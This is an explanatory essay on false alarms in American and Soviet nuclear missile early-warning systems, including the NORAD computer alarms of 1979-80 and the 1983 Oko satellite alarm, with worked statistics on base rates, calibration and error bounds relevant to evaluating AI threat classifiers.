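# False alarms in nuclear early warning and what they imply for AI threat classifiers

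## How missile warning works and how its errors are counted

Nuclear early warning means detecting an attack soon enough to act before the weapons arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union built networks of radars and satellites for this during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still run theirs. China is developing the ability to strike back on warning, before incoming warheads explode, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another, so every warning of a nuclear missile attack has been a false alarm, meaning a warning when no attack is under way.

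Some of these alarms lasted a minute or two and never left the command posts, while others sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They bear on artificial intelligence because engineers can now build a threat detector as a classifier that learns its rules from training data, instead of writing the rules by hand. That data cannot include a real nuclear missile attack, because none has ever happened. To judge how far to trust such a detector, it helps to know what existing systems do with a warning and how to count errors without a real attack to compare against.

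### From rocket plume to command post

A ballistic missile is easiest to detect while its motor burns. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of presidential launch authority, describes how the warning data travels. US satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the missile's exhaust almost instantly and send the reading to ground stations. The stations forward it to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that assesses warnings of attack on North America; to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the US nuclear forces; and to the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. The United States began deploying the current satellites in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control.

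The satellite records a bright infrared source, which may or may not be a rocket. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the product of a Senate investigation, describe the method of the time, which was to compare the new heat signature with those from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give similar readings. If operators tune the system to ignore them, it may miss a missile, but if they tune it to catch every missile, harmless readings overwhelm the command posts. They called this balance "a continuing problem", and it has remained one. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that lists the aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the potential for wrong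 reports, but it "can never be eliminated".

Next, radars at five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, bounce radio waves off the object itself, and computers work out from its track where it started and where it will land. The radars reach about 3,000 miles, and Knight-Boyle puts their first contact with a long-range missile at roughly ten minutes after launch. Radars can also mistake other objects for missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that on 3 October 1979 a radar built to find submarine-launched missiles picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact.

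Computers then combine the sensor data. In 1980 the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to four command posts. One of these was NORAD, which also sent the other three its own analysis of the same data. Duty officers at those three posts could therefore compare two separate displays of any submarine-launched attack. Data from every other sensor reached them only through NORAD.

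The last step in missile warning is human judgment. Today the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report an apparent launch to their commanders and say how confident they initially are that an attack is coming.

### The minutes available

The Congressional Research Service estimates that a land-based missile takes around 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and that one from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. Warning time is shorter, by an amount that depends on the sensor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives warning times of about 15 minutes for the northern radars of the early 1960s and 25 to 30 minutes for the infrared satellites that followed. A separate 1960s system for submarine launches off the North American coast gave three to seven minutes of warning.

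The president gets only part of this time, because officers have to assess the warning and find the president, and a launch order has to reach the crews and take effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report takes about a third of a land-based missile's flight time.

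In October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported a missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the line during the alarm and wrote Brzezinski a memo the same day. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes how he heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

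### Dual phenomenology and the three conferences

A second radar would have helped that officer, but the US system aims for stronger confirmation. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, two sensors that use different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, should agree before anyone believes in an attack. Glare can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar no solid object on a ballistic path to track. A dead rocket body reflects radar but has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. Two unrelated things usually have to go wrong at about the same time for both kinds of sensor to be wrong together.

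Comparing the two streams of data doesn't protect against a fault in a computer or display that both share, because that fault can make the two streams falsely appear to agree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault misleads several supposedly separate sensors or displays at once.

Accounts differ on how binding the rule is. The Jamestown Foundation says the US military must meet it before launching a retaliatory strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by a serving Air Force officer, left an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". Knight-Boyle points out that a president under time pressure may order a launch before the radars have provided any data. It seems safest to read dual phenomenology as a standard for the people who assess a warning, not as a physical barrier to launch.

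Those people confer by telephone. During the 1979 and 1980 alarms, they had three levels of conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe.

| Conference | What prompts it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | A sensor reading that someone has to evaluate, or a change in the sensors' set-up | Duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center and its alternate |
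| Threat assessment conference | The NORAD commander finds a possible threat | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Missile attack conference | The threat persists | All senior personnel, including the president |

Display conferences took place daily, and nearly all were routine. Each ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference could also order steps to help forces survive, such as readying an airborne command post. When the senators reported in October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Even at that level, the president may not have joined automatically. According to the National Security Archive's account of the earlier Cold War procedure, the most senior person on the call decided whether to involve the president.

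The level of a conference is only a rough guide to how worried its members were. During the alarm of 3 June 1980, the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, so that everyone would hear at once that there was no threat.

The current process is similar. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that it brings in advisers first and the president last. In a massive surprise attack, though, the officers on duty would probably bring in the president immediately. If the president then wants to discuss strike options, officials open a separate nuclear decision conference.

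### Launch, threat and attack

Missile warning involves three separate questions: whether a rocket has been launched, whether it is heading toward the country being warned, and whether it is an attack. People tend to treat these as one question, but sensors can provide only part of the answer.

The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses distinguishes three technical steps. Detection picks an event out of the background noise. Discrimination uses features such as direction and location to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification sends the result to the command centers. The instruction defines a "missile threat" as any missile event that could threaten North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces or allies. This definition is based on location and direction, and neither the heat of a plume nor the shape of a track shows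 why somebody fired. People have to judge intent by weighing the number of missiles, their apparent targets and the state of relations with the other country.

Officers rule out most real launches as attacks by checking where the missiles are heading. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, counted about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, which duty officers dismissed quickly because the tracks generally pointed elsewhere. A few took longer to dismiss. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and the "threat fan" of one of them, the area where it might land, appeared to include the United States. The system had correctly detected a launch, but the missile's destination was uncertain for a while, and there was no attack. An excellent record of detecting launches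 can therefore provide almost no evidence of how well a detector identifies attacks.

In an accidental launch, a missile is launched without a valid order because of a technical fault or an unauthorized act. Sensors that reported it heading for a city would be correct, but anyone who read it as a deliberate attack would be mistaken.

A near miss is an event that moved forces or leaders some way towards using weapons by mistake. Many false alarms never get that far, and a near miss can begin without one, for instance when one side misreads the other's exercise. Whether a particular alarm counts as a near miss is partly a matter of judgement. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the alarms of June 1980 had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the audit office of Congress, said that NORAD's recent false messages had "nearly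 caused an international crisis". Both accounts can be true, because an international crisis need not bring nuclear war close.

### Counting errors

The terms for errors are easiest to learn from an everyday example. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The base rate, which is how often the event being looked for occurs, regardless of any alarms, is 1%. The test flags 90 of the 100 sick people, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5%.

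The clinic now has 585 alarms, of which 90 are true. The predictive value, meaning the share of alarms that are true, is 90/585, or about 15%. A patient told that the test was "90% sensitive" might have expected a much higher share.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the head count. In its odds form, with D for having the disease and + for a positive test, it reads:

$$\frac{P(D \mid +)}{P(\text{not } D \mid +)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(+ \mid D)}{P(+ \mid \text{not } D)}$$

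The odds after a positive test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the clinic, the odds before the test are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds afterwards are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a probability of 2/13, again about 15%.

If the disease is rarer, affecting one person in 10,000, and the test is just as accurate, the odds of disease after a positive result are 18 to 9,999, so fewer than two positive results in a thousand are true. The same calculation applies to missile warning, where the base rate is far lower still.

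The formula also shows why dual phenomenology helps. Suppose everyone who tests positive in the first example takes a second, equally good test that uses a different chemical reaction, so its errors are independent of the first test's. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, and raises the predictive value from 15% to 77%. But if the second test reacts to the same harmless protein that caused the first test's false positives, every healthy person who tested positive the first time will do so again, and the second result is useless as confirmation.

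A false positive rate is easy to confuse with a false alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms per unit of time, usually per year. The yearly false alarm rate is the false positive rate multiplied by the number of harmless observations the detector makes in a year. A sensor that wrongly flags one in a million harmless observations, and makes ten million of them a year, raises ten false alarms a year. In a clinic the obvious unit is a patient, but a satellite "observation" could be one image, one hot spot or one day of watching. A very small false positive rate for a warning sensor therefore means little unless the unit is specified. The yearly false alarm rate doesn't depend on that choice, and it can be estimated from historical records.

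When operators lower the threshold for an alarm, sensitivity and the false positive rate usually both rise. The United States applies two standards to its missile warnings. Hayes explains that for short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, which means they want reports fast and accept more false ones. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous". That word recurs throughout the 2011 instruction, but Hayes thinks the standard is unrealistic because real information usually arrives degraded.

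Calibration is how closely a detector's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster who quotes the yearly average every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Checking calibration requires many reports with known outcomes. The "high confidence" that Odom heard in October 1979 came with a false report, but that single case can't show whether NORAD was overconfident in general.

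### What a clean record can prove

A system that has made no errors in n trials may still have a true error rate well above zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n.

If each trial has an independent chance p of going wrong, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n when p is small. The three in the rule comes from rounding −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. With 300 clean trials the rule gives 1%, and the exact figure is 0.99%. With only ten it gives 30% against an exact 26%, so it errs on the side of caution when n is small. The "95%" means that if the true error rate were above the bound, n clean trials in a row would occur less than one time in twenty.

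The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claimed error rate. Showing by testing that a detector errs less than once in a million trials requires about three million trials without an error. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

For events that occur over time, the number of years observed, T, replaces n. If false alarms occur randomly at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting that to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. A burglar alarm that has been silent for ten years could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3 per year, or roughly one every three years.

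Both versions assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Strictly speaking, replacing the software or the sensor therefore resets n to 0.

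## NORAD's computer false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented American false alarms took place while NORAD was replacing its computers. The new system, called 427M, came on line in 1979. By 1981 GAO counted 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions in it. Between November 1979 and June 1980, the system falsely reported a Soviet missile attack four times. The false data came from NORAD's own computers and from the equipment that passed their results to the other command posts, and no sensor mistook anything for a missile on any of those four days.

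### 9 November 1979

The fullest official account of that day's false alarm is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Data describing an imaginary Soviet attack reached the displays that NORAD used for real ones. The system automatically relayed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD staff couldn't tell at first glance that the attack was imaginary, so they began the checks for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, the second of the three conference levels.

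Within a minute, by Brown's account, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed readings that made no sense in a real mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the infrared satellites showed no launches and the radars tracked no missiles, though both were working normally. Staff at NORAD began to notice the mismatch at about the same time. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference participants judged the threat false, and nobody called a missile attack conference.

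The officers outside NORAD could reach this view so fast because they could compare NORAD's picture with direct sensor data, which showed no attack. Wright (2015) reports in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that NORAD also checked with the radar sites and learned that they were detecting nothing.

According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters had already taken off, along with the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. It left Andrews Air Force Base with neither the president nor the defense secretary on board. Brown listed both launches among the problems to correct and promised clearer rules for them. He also told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for the nuclear forces. Wright disagrees, writing that missile crews were on heightened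 alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had reason to play down the incident, but he was writing to the president within two weeks of it, and his version seems safer to rely on. Bomber crews did go to their planes in June 1980, so later accounts may have merged the two incidents.

Sources also disagree about how long the alarm lasted. Brown counts six minutes from the first alarm to the conference's verdict. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes of test data, and eight minutes from its appearance to NORAD's assessment that no strategic attack was under way. A 2020 National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes but has NORAD concluding that an "Attack Was Underway", probably because a "no" is missing. A NORAD commander who believed an attack was under way at that point would have moved to a missile attack conference, and none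 took place. The gap between six and eight minutes is harder to explain, but the conference may have reached its verdict two minutes before NORAD issued its formal assessment. The same headline gives 1,400 missiles on the screens, which is compatible with Brown's 200 if he counted only those from submarines.

Carter learned of all this late, and wrote on his copy of Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a catalogue of documents from his presidency. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could tell from it what had happened.

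Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev objected in a message to Carter on 14 November that, according to reports, neither the president nor the defense secretary had heard about the warning. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed this as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviets had a point. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

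### The "training tape"

The November alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The usual explanation is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Newspapers printed this within days, based on Pentagon briefings, and Wright repeated it in 2015, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. A tape may well have been used, since the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake. However, the purpose was to test the computers, and nobody established that a person had loaded the wrong tape.

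Smith, an Air Force writer, has since given a more definite account in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, saying that testers were supposed to try new warning software on an off-line backup but ran it on the operational system. Smith also says the command centers notified the president, which Carter's note contradicts, so the rest of the account needs some caution too. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that he couldn't say whether human error, computer error or a combination had caused the alarm, and NORAD couldn't reproduce the exact failure.

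NORAD was running development tests on computers connected to the live warning system because it had no others. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer and that the request had failed for "lack of funds". The remedy therefore had to include more than better training, which might have been enough if a careless technician had been to blame.

### Half an hour on 3 June 1980

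The next alarm, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. The display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars, while the one at the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Brown described the episode to Carter in a 7 June memo, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980). Budura (1980) noted in a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, that the displays at NORAD and the main Pentagon post stayed clear. Nobody alerted any forces, and NORAD's technicians began to look for the cause.

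They hadn't found it when the fault came back six days later. The following sequence for 3 June comes from Hart and Goldwater's account and Brown's memo.

| Time since the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 2:26 a.m. in Washington) | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States |
| 18 seconds | The number jumps; Brown gives it as 200 |
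| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | After a clear spell, its display shows 2,020 missiles, attributed to the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer there calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
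| 32 minutes | The conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command's staff telephoned NORAD about the first display, and NORAD told them it had no sign of a launch. Once the screen cleared, the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their seats. At Andrews, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff. By then the threat had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the aircraft to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the defense secretary.

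The Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft, known as "Blue Eagle", did take off. Hart and Goldwater put its takeoff after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and the aircraft stayed up for several hours. The National Security Archive calls the reasons mysterious, but Brown told Carter that the Pacific Command launched it because a threat assessment conference had convened. The conference triggered the launch procedure even though it was meant partly to close the alarm.

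People also made errors. Budura records that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported indications of submarine-launched missiles while the conference was still in session. A week later, Bartholomew told the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980) that each June alarm had lasted about three minutes. Officers needed about as long to recognize the data as false (two to three minutes, according to Brown), but the bomber crews spent about ten times as long on alert as each alarm lasted.

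### Twos in place of zeros

After 3 June, Carter immediately wanted to know what had triggered the display. Brzezinski replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that Pentagon officials did "not yet know" and were disturbed enough to order a much wider review under William Perry, a senior defense official.

Investigators eventually traced the fault to a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. Hart and Goldwater call it a communications multiplexer, and Brown calls it a minicomputer. It played no part in detecting or analyzing missiles. NORAD sent these messages continuously, even when it had nothing to report, to check that the lines were open. The line checks used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random, so the false numbers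 varied between command posts and between types of missile.

A very small electrical fault is enough to cause this. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, so one stuck bit can turn "000" into "002", "200" or "220". The figure of 9,000 missiles on 28 May doesn't fit this explanation, because 9 differs from 0 in two other bits. Either the fault was more complicated than the official description, or somebody misread or misreported the number.

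NORAD's own screens showed no sign of an attack throughout because data reached them by another route. This gave NORAD a good basis for telling the others that there was no attack, but it also meant that NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending out.

### 6 June, and whether the chip failed again

After 3 June NORAD installed a software trap to detect the error if it recurred and interrupt the transmission. It then ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap didn't stop it. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Seconds later the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate post's showed 2,020. The six is another figure that 2s alone can't produce. Crews went to their aircraft and started engines for the second time in four days.

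The response was shorter this time. The Pentagon called a missile display conference two minutes after the first false display, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the numbers, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The alarm apparently did not lead to a threat assessment conference, although GAO lists one for 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, reports that officers contained the alarm below that level, and the president's airborne command post did not move. Hart and Goldwater don't list such a conference for that day either.

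Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had "been unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Brown's account can be reconciled with Hart and Goldwater's statement that NORAD reproduced the mistake on 6 June. On that day the whole system failed again, in its original configuration and with the suspected chip still in place. The later tests were on the chip itself, which did not fail. Intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce in a separate test, since they can depend on heat, voltage or the parts around them.

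The diagnosis therefore rests on inference. Ford Aerospace, one of the system's contractors, analyzed the failures with NORAD's engineers and concluded that the chip had caused them. Four separate analyses found that tarnish on the chip's pins was not to blame. None of this shows why the chip failed. An assistant secretary's report to Brown of 14 June describes a two-day review at NORAD by a task force of outside experts. The National Security Archive notes that the task force considered the chip the most likely cause but was not fully certain. The fault was clearly in the message equipment, and the 46-cent chip was probably the part responsible.

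### Random errors and plausible ones

Hart and Goldwater's interviews produced three reasons why the command posts disbelieved the data of 3 June within minutes:

1. The sensors had detected no missiles.
2. The numbers followed no logical sequence that a missile launch would produce.
3. The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers from one another.

The second and third reasons depended on luck. The faulty chip happened to insert 2s at random, so the totals were absurd and differed from one recipient to the next. Even someone who knew nothing about radar might have grown suspicious of a screen that went from two missiles to 200 to none to 2,020.

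In November 1979 neither of these clues was available. Programmers had written the scenario to resemble a Soviet attack, and the system sent the same picture to every command post. Wright observes that because the alarm appeared at four places, it did not look like a local glitch. But all four displays were repeating one source, so this was a common-cause failure, and four matching displays were no stronger evidence of an attack than one. The direct sensor readings were the only check that worked in both years.

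Even that check had a gap, because the northern radars reported only through NORAD. When Strategic Air Command's display indicated on 3 June that these radars had detected 2,020 missiles, its officers couldn't look at the radars' raw data. They could see that the satellites had registered no launches, and they could telephone NORAD. If the satellites had been out of action, the officers would have had to rely on NORAD alone to tell them whether its computer was wrong.

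### Brzezinski's night call

In the best-known story about these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again and told him that the rest of the warning network had detected no launches. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, tells the story in a 1996 memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. Gates blames exercise tapes, so in 2012 the Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. UPI still reported in 2019 that analysts watched the apparent November attack unfold at 3 a.m., a time that may have come from this story.

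Most of the details fit 3 June 1980 better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas the November conference reached its conclusion in six to eight minutes. The figure 2,200 contains only 2s and zeros, and 250 is close to the 220 on the Pentagon's display. Brzezinski told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes, and on 3 June the crews were in their aircraft with engines running. Odom was also on the line that night, and the Archive's 2020 headline quotes his remark that he had monitored the call and found it "eerie".

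A third date has added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes the Oregon alarm of 3 October 1979, which reached Odom at four in the morning. That alarm involved one missile, and Brzezinski was not on the call. The call to Brzezinski most likely took place on 3 June 1980, and he or Gates later confused its cause with that of the November alarm. Some doubt remains because Brzezinski's memo to Carter about the June alarm does not mention that he was woken.

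### The repairs

NORAD's remedies after November 1979 dealt with testing. Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. The Air Force then funded a separate test center in Colorado Springs with a working equivalent of the Cheyenne Mountain computers, so that programmers could develop and stress-test software away from the live system. The center cost $16 million, according to GAO, and began operating in September 1980. Reviewers also looked at the rules for launching fighters. NORAD launched none in June 1980, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that officials had learned from the November false alarm.

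After 3 June the command posts opened a permanent secure telephone line, called "Voice Tell", so that officers could overrule a false display by talking to one another. The other early measure was the software trap. After the trap failed, NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. This bypassed the suspect device, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment.

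More lasting changes followed over the summer:

- NORAD replaced the zero-filled attack messages with ordinary line-test messages, so that a corrupted line check could no longer resemble an attack.
- New software traced each outgoing message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded whenever an attack message went out. NORAD's commander now had to release all outgoing warnings.
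- Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, now had under most conditions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If a 0 has become a 2, the two numbers differ, showing that the message was damaged. This check would not have caught the false alarm of November 1979, because the system transmitted the false attack without error. The change to Strategic Air Command's orders covers more cases, since comparing NORAD's picture with the sensors exposes a false attack however it got into the computers.

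GAO thought the computers themselves were inadequate. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, whose software was not built to process data as it arrived. Programmers spent nearly $3 million a year working around this, almost a quarter of NORAD's software resources, and NORAD postponed 49 warning requirements for lack of capacity. Eight contractors reported to four Air Force offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

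GAO's auditors attributed the false alarms to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages, not directly to the problems described above. Senators Hart and Goldwater thought the normal purchasing rules guaranteed obsolete equipment and wanted missile warning exempted from them, but GAO found no link between those rules and the failures and saw no need for a blanket exemption.

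### Brown's confidence and its critics

In November 1979, Brown wrote to Carter that he found "considerable reassurance" in how people had handled a freak event. But on 7 June 1980, after three failures in ten days, he wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning.

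Brown nevertheless went further in a 13 June memo suggesting answers to public questions. He wrote that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but that human safeguards would "catch all false alerts no matter how they are generated", and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Bartholomew, at the State Department, similarly argued that the computer was only a burglar alarm, with no direct part in a decision to retaliate.

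Much supports this view. In all four alarms, people rejected the computers' output, and nobody launched a weapon. Most of the visible reactions were precautions that the system required even when the data looked doubtful. The United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air continuously in the 1950s and 1960s, but by 1980 they waited on the ground. Brown explained that crews therefore had to react to any missile warning, however unlikely, so that an attack would not trap them there. Several more decisions separated starting the engines from sending a bomber to its target.

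But four successes are too few to show that people would catch all such alarms. With no failures in four trials, the method behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 53% on the chance that people would miss a given alarm of this kind. The evidence is even weaker than that because the three alarms of 1980 were not independent: they came from the same fault. Officers dismissed many other warnings in those years, but most were routine sensor readings that took little judgment to dismiss.

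The result also depended on duplicate warning paths, not only on people. Brown wrote in November that these paths had "provided the basis for correct decisions". Officers disbelieved the false attack because a second set of readings contradicted it. If the same fault had corrupted both sets, equally conscientious officers might well have been wrong.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose *The Limits of Safety* (1993) the National Security Archive summarizes, argued that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a period of serious tension could have led officers to launch the bombers or worse. Wright adds the case of a radar picking up an unrelated launch during a false alarm. With 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year and half an hour of flight for each, a test missile was in the air for 25 to 30 of the year's 8,760 hours, so an alarm at a random time had roughly a 1 in 300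 chance of overlapping with one. That chance is small for any single alarm, and most test tracks pointed away from the United States, but tests and false alarms may not be independent, since both could become more common in a crisis.

Sagan's larger complaint was about how organizations learn. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in any system with so many closely connected parts, and as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, which let them treat each event as closed once they had dealt with that cause. Events bear him out to a fair extent. Hartinger assured the Air Force in March 1980 that stringent safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November alarm. The safeguards addressed that failure, but less than three months later a different one sent the bomber crews running.

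Some insiders shared the concern about self-examination. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski in June 1980 to set up an outside commission at once, because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted to head off public criticism. Brown warned Carter in July that "another, unrelated malfunction" might someday cause another false alert. He disagreed with Sagan about whether people would always catch it.

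In the late 1970s, American war plans came to include an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that this weakened an older safeguard, which was to wait for confirmation that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already landed. Under the older approach, officers fooled by a false alarm for ten minutes would have had time to discover the mistake. With missiles ready for almost instant launch and a plan to use them on warning, officers might have no more than those ten minutes to discover it.

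Brown's assurances and the repairs did not cover the Soviet side. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond with an alert, setting off a chain reaction. A defense official would give no guarantee and answered, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

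## The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm began with a sensor, unlike the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, in which the sensors worked properly and showed no attack. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a warning satellite registered infrared light from the direction of the American missile fields, and computers on the ground classified it as a missile launch, then as several. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but some specialists on Soviet nuclear forces doubt that one was close.

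### Looking along the edge of the Earth

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, an archaic Russian word for "eye". *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reconstructs its design, partly from the satellites' orbits. American warning satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth and have to pick out a rocket plume against clouds, snow and sea. The first Oko satellites could not do that, so they looked sideways along the edge of the planet, where a rising missile stands out against black space.

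This works only when the satellite is low in the sky as seen from the missile, no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon. From a steeper angle, the Earth is behind the plume. The Soviet Union therefore used long, narrow orbits with altitudes from 600 km to 39,700 km. A satellite moves slowest at the top of such an orbit, so each one lingered high over the northern hemisphere and had a useful view of the American bases for about six hours a day. Four satellites were just enough for continuous cover, and the full design had nine.

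Western analysts usually attribute this choice to poor Soviet sensors. Podvig thinks other reasons mattered about as much. The Soviet military wanted warning only of missiles launched from American soil, because it did not think submarine missiles alone could disarm Soviet forces. A geostationary satellite directly above the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. Early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years, which made the more expensive launches to geostationary orbit poor value.

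Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains another advantage of the sideways view. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow near the Earth's edge crosses a long stretch of air before it reaches the satellite, and the air absorbs much of it. The designers also made the orbits overlap, partly so that direct sunlight or cloud reflections would not blind every satellite at once. According to RFE/RL, they also had a computer program to filter out reflected sunlight, but it failed on the night of the alarm.

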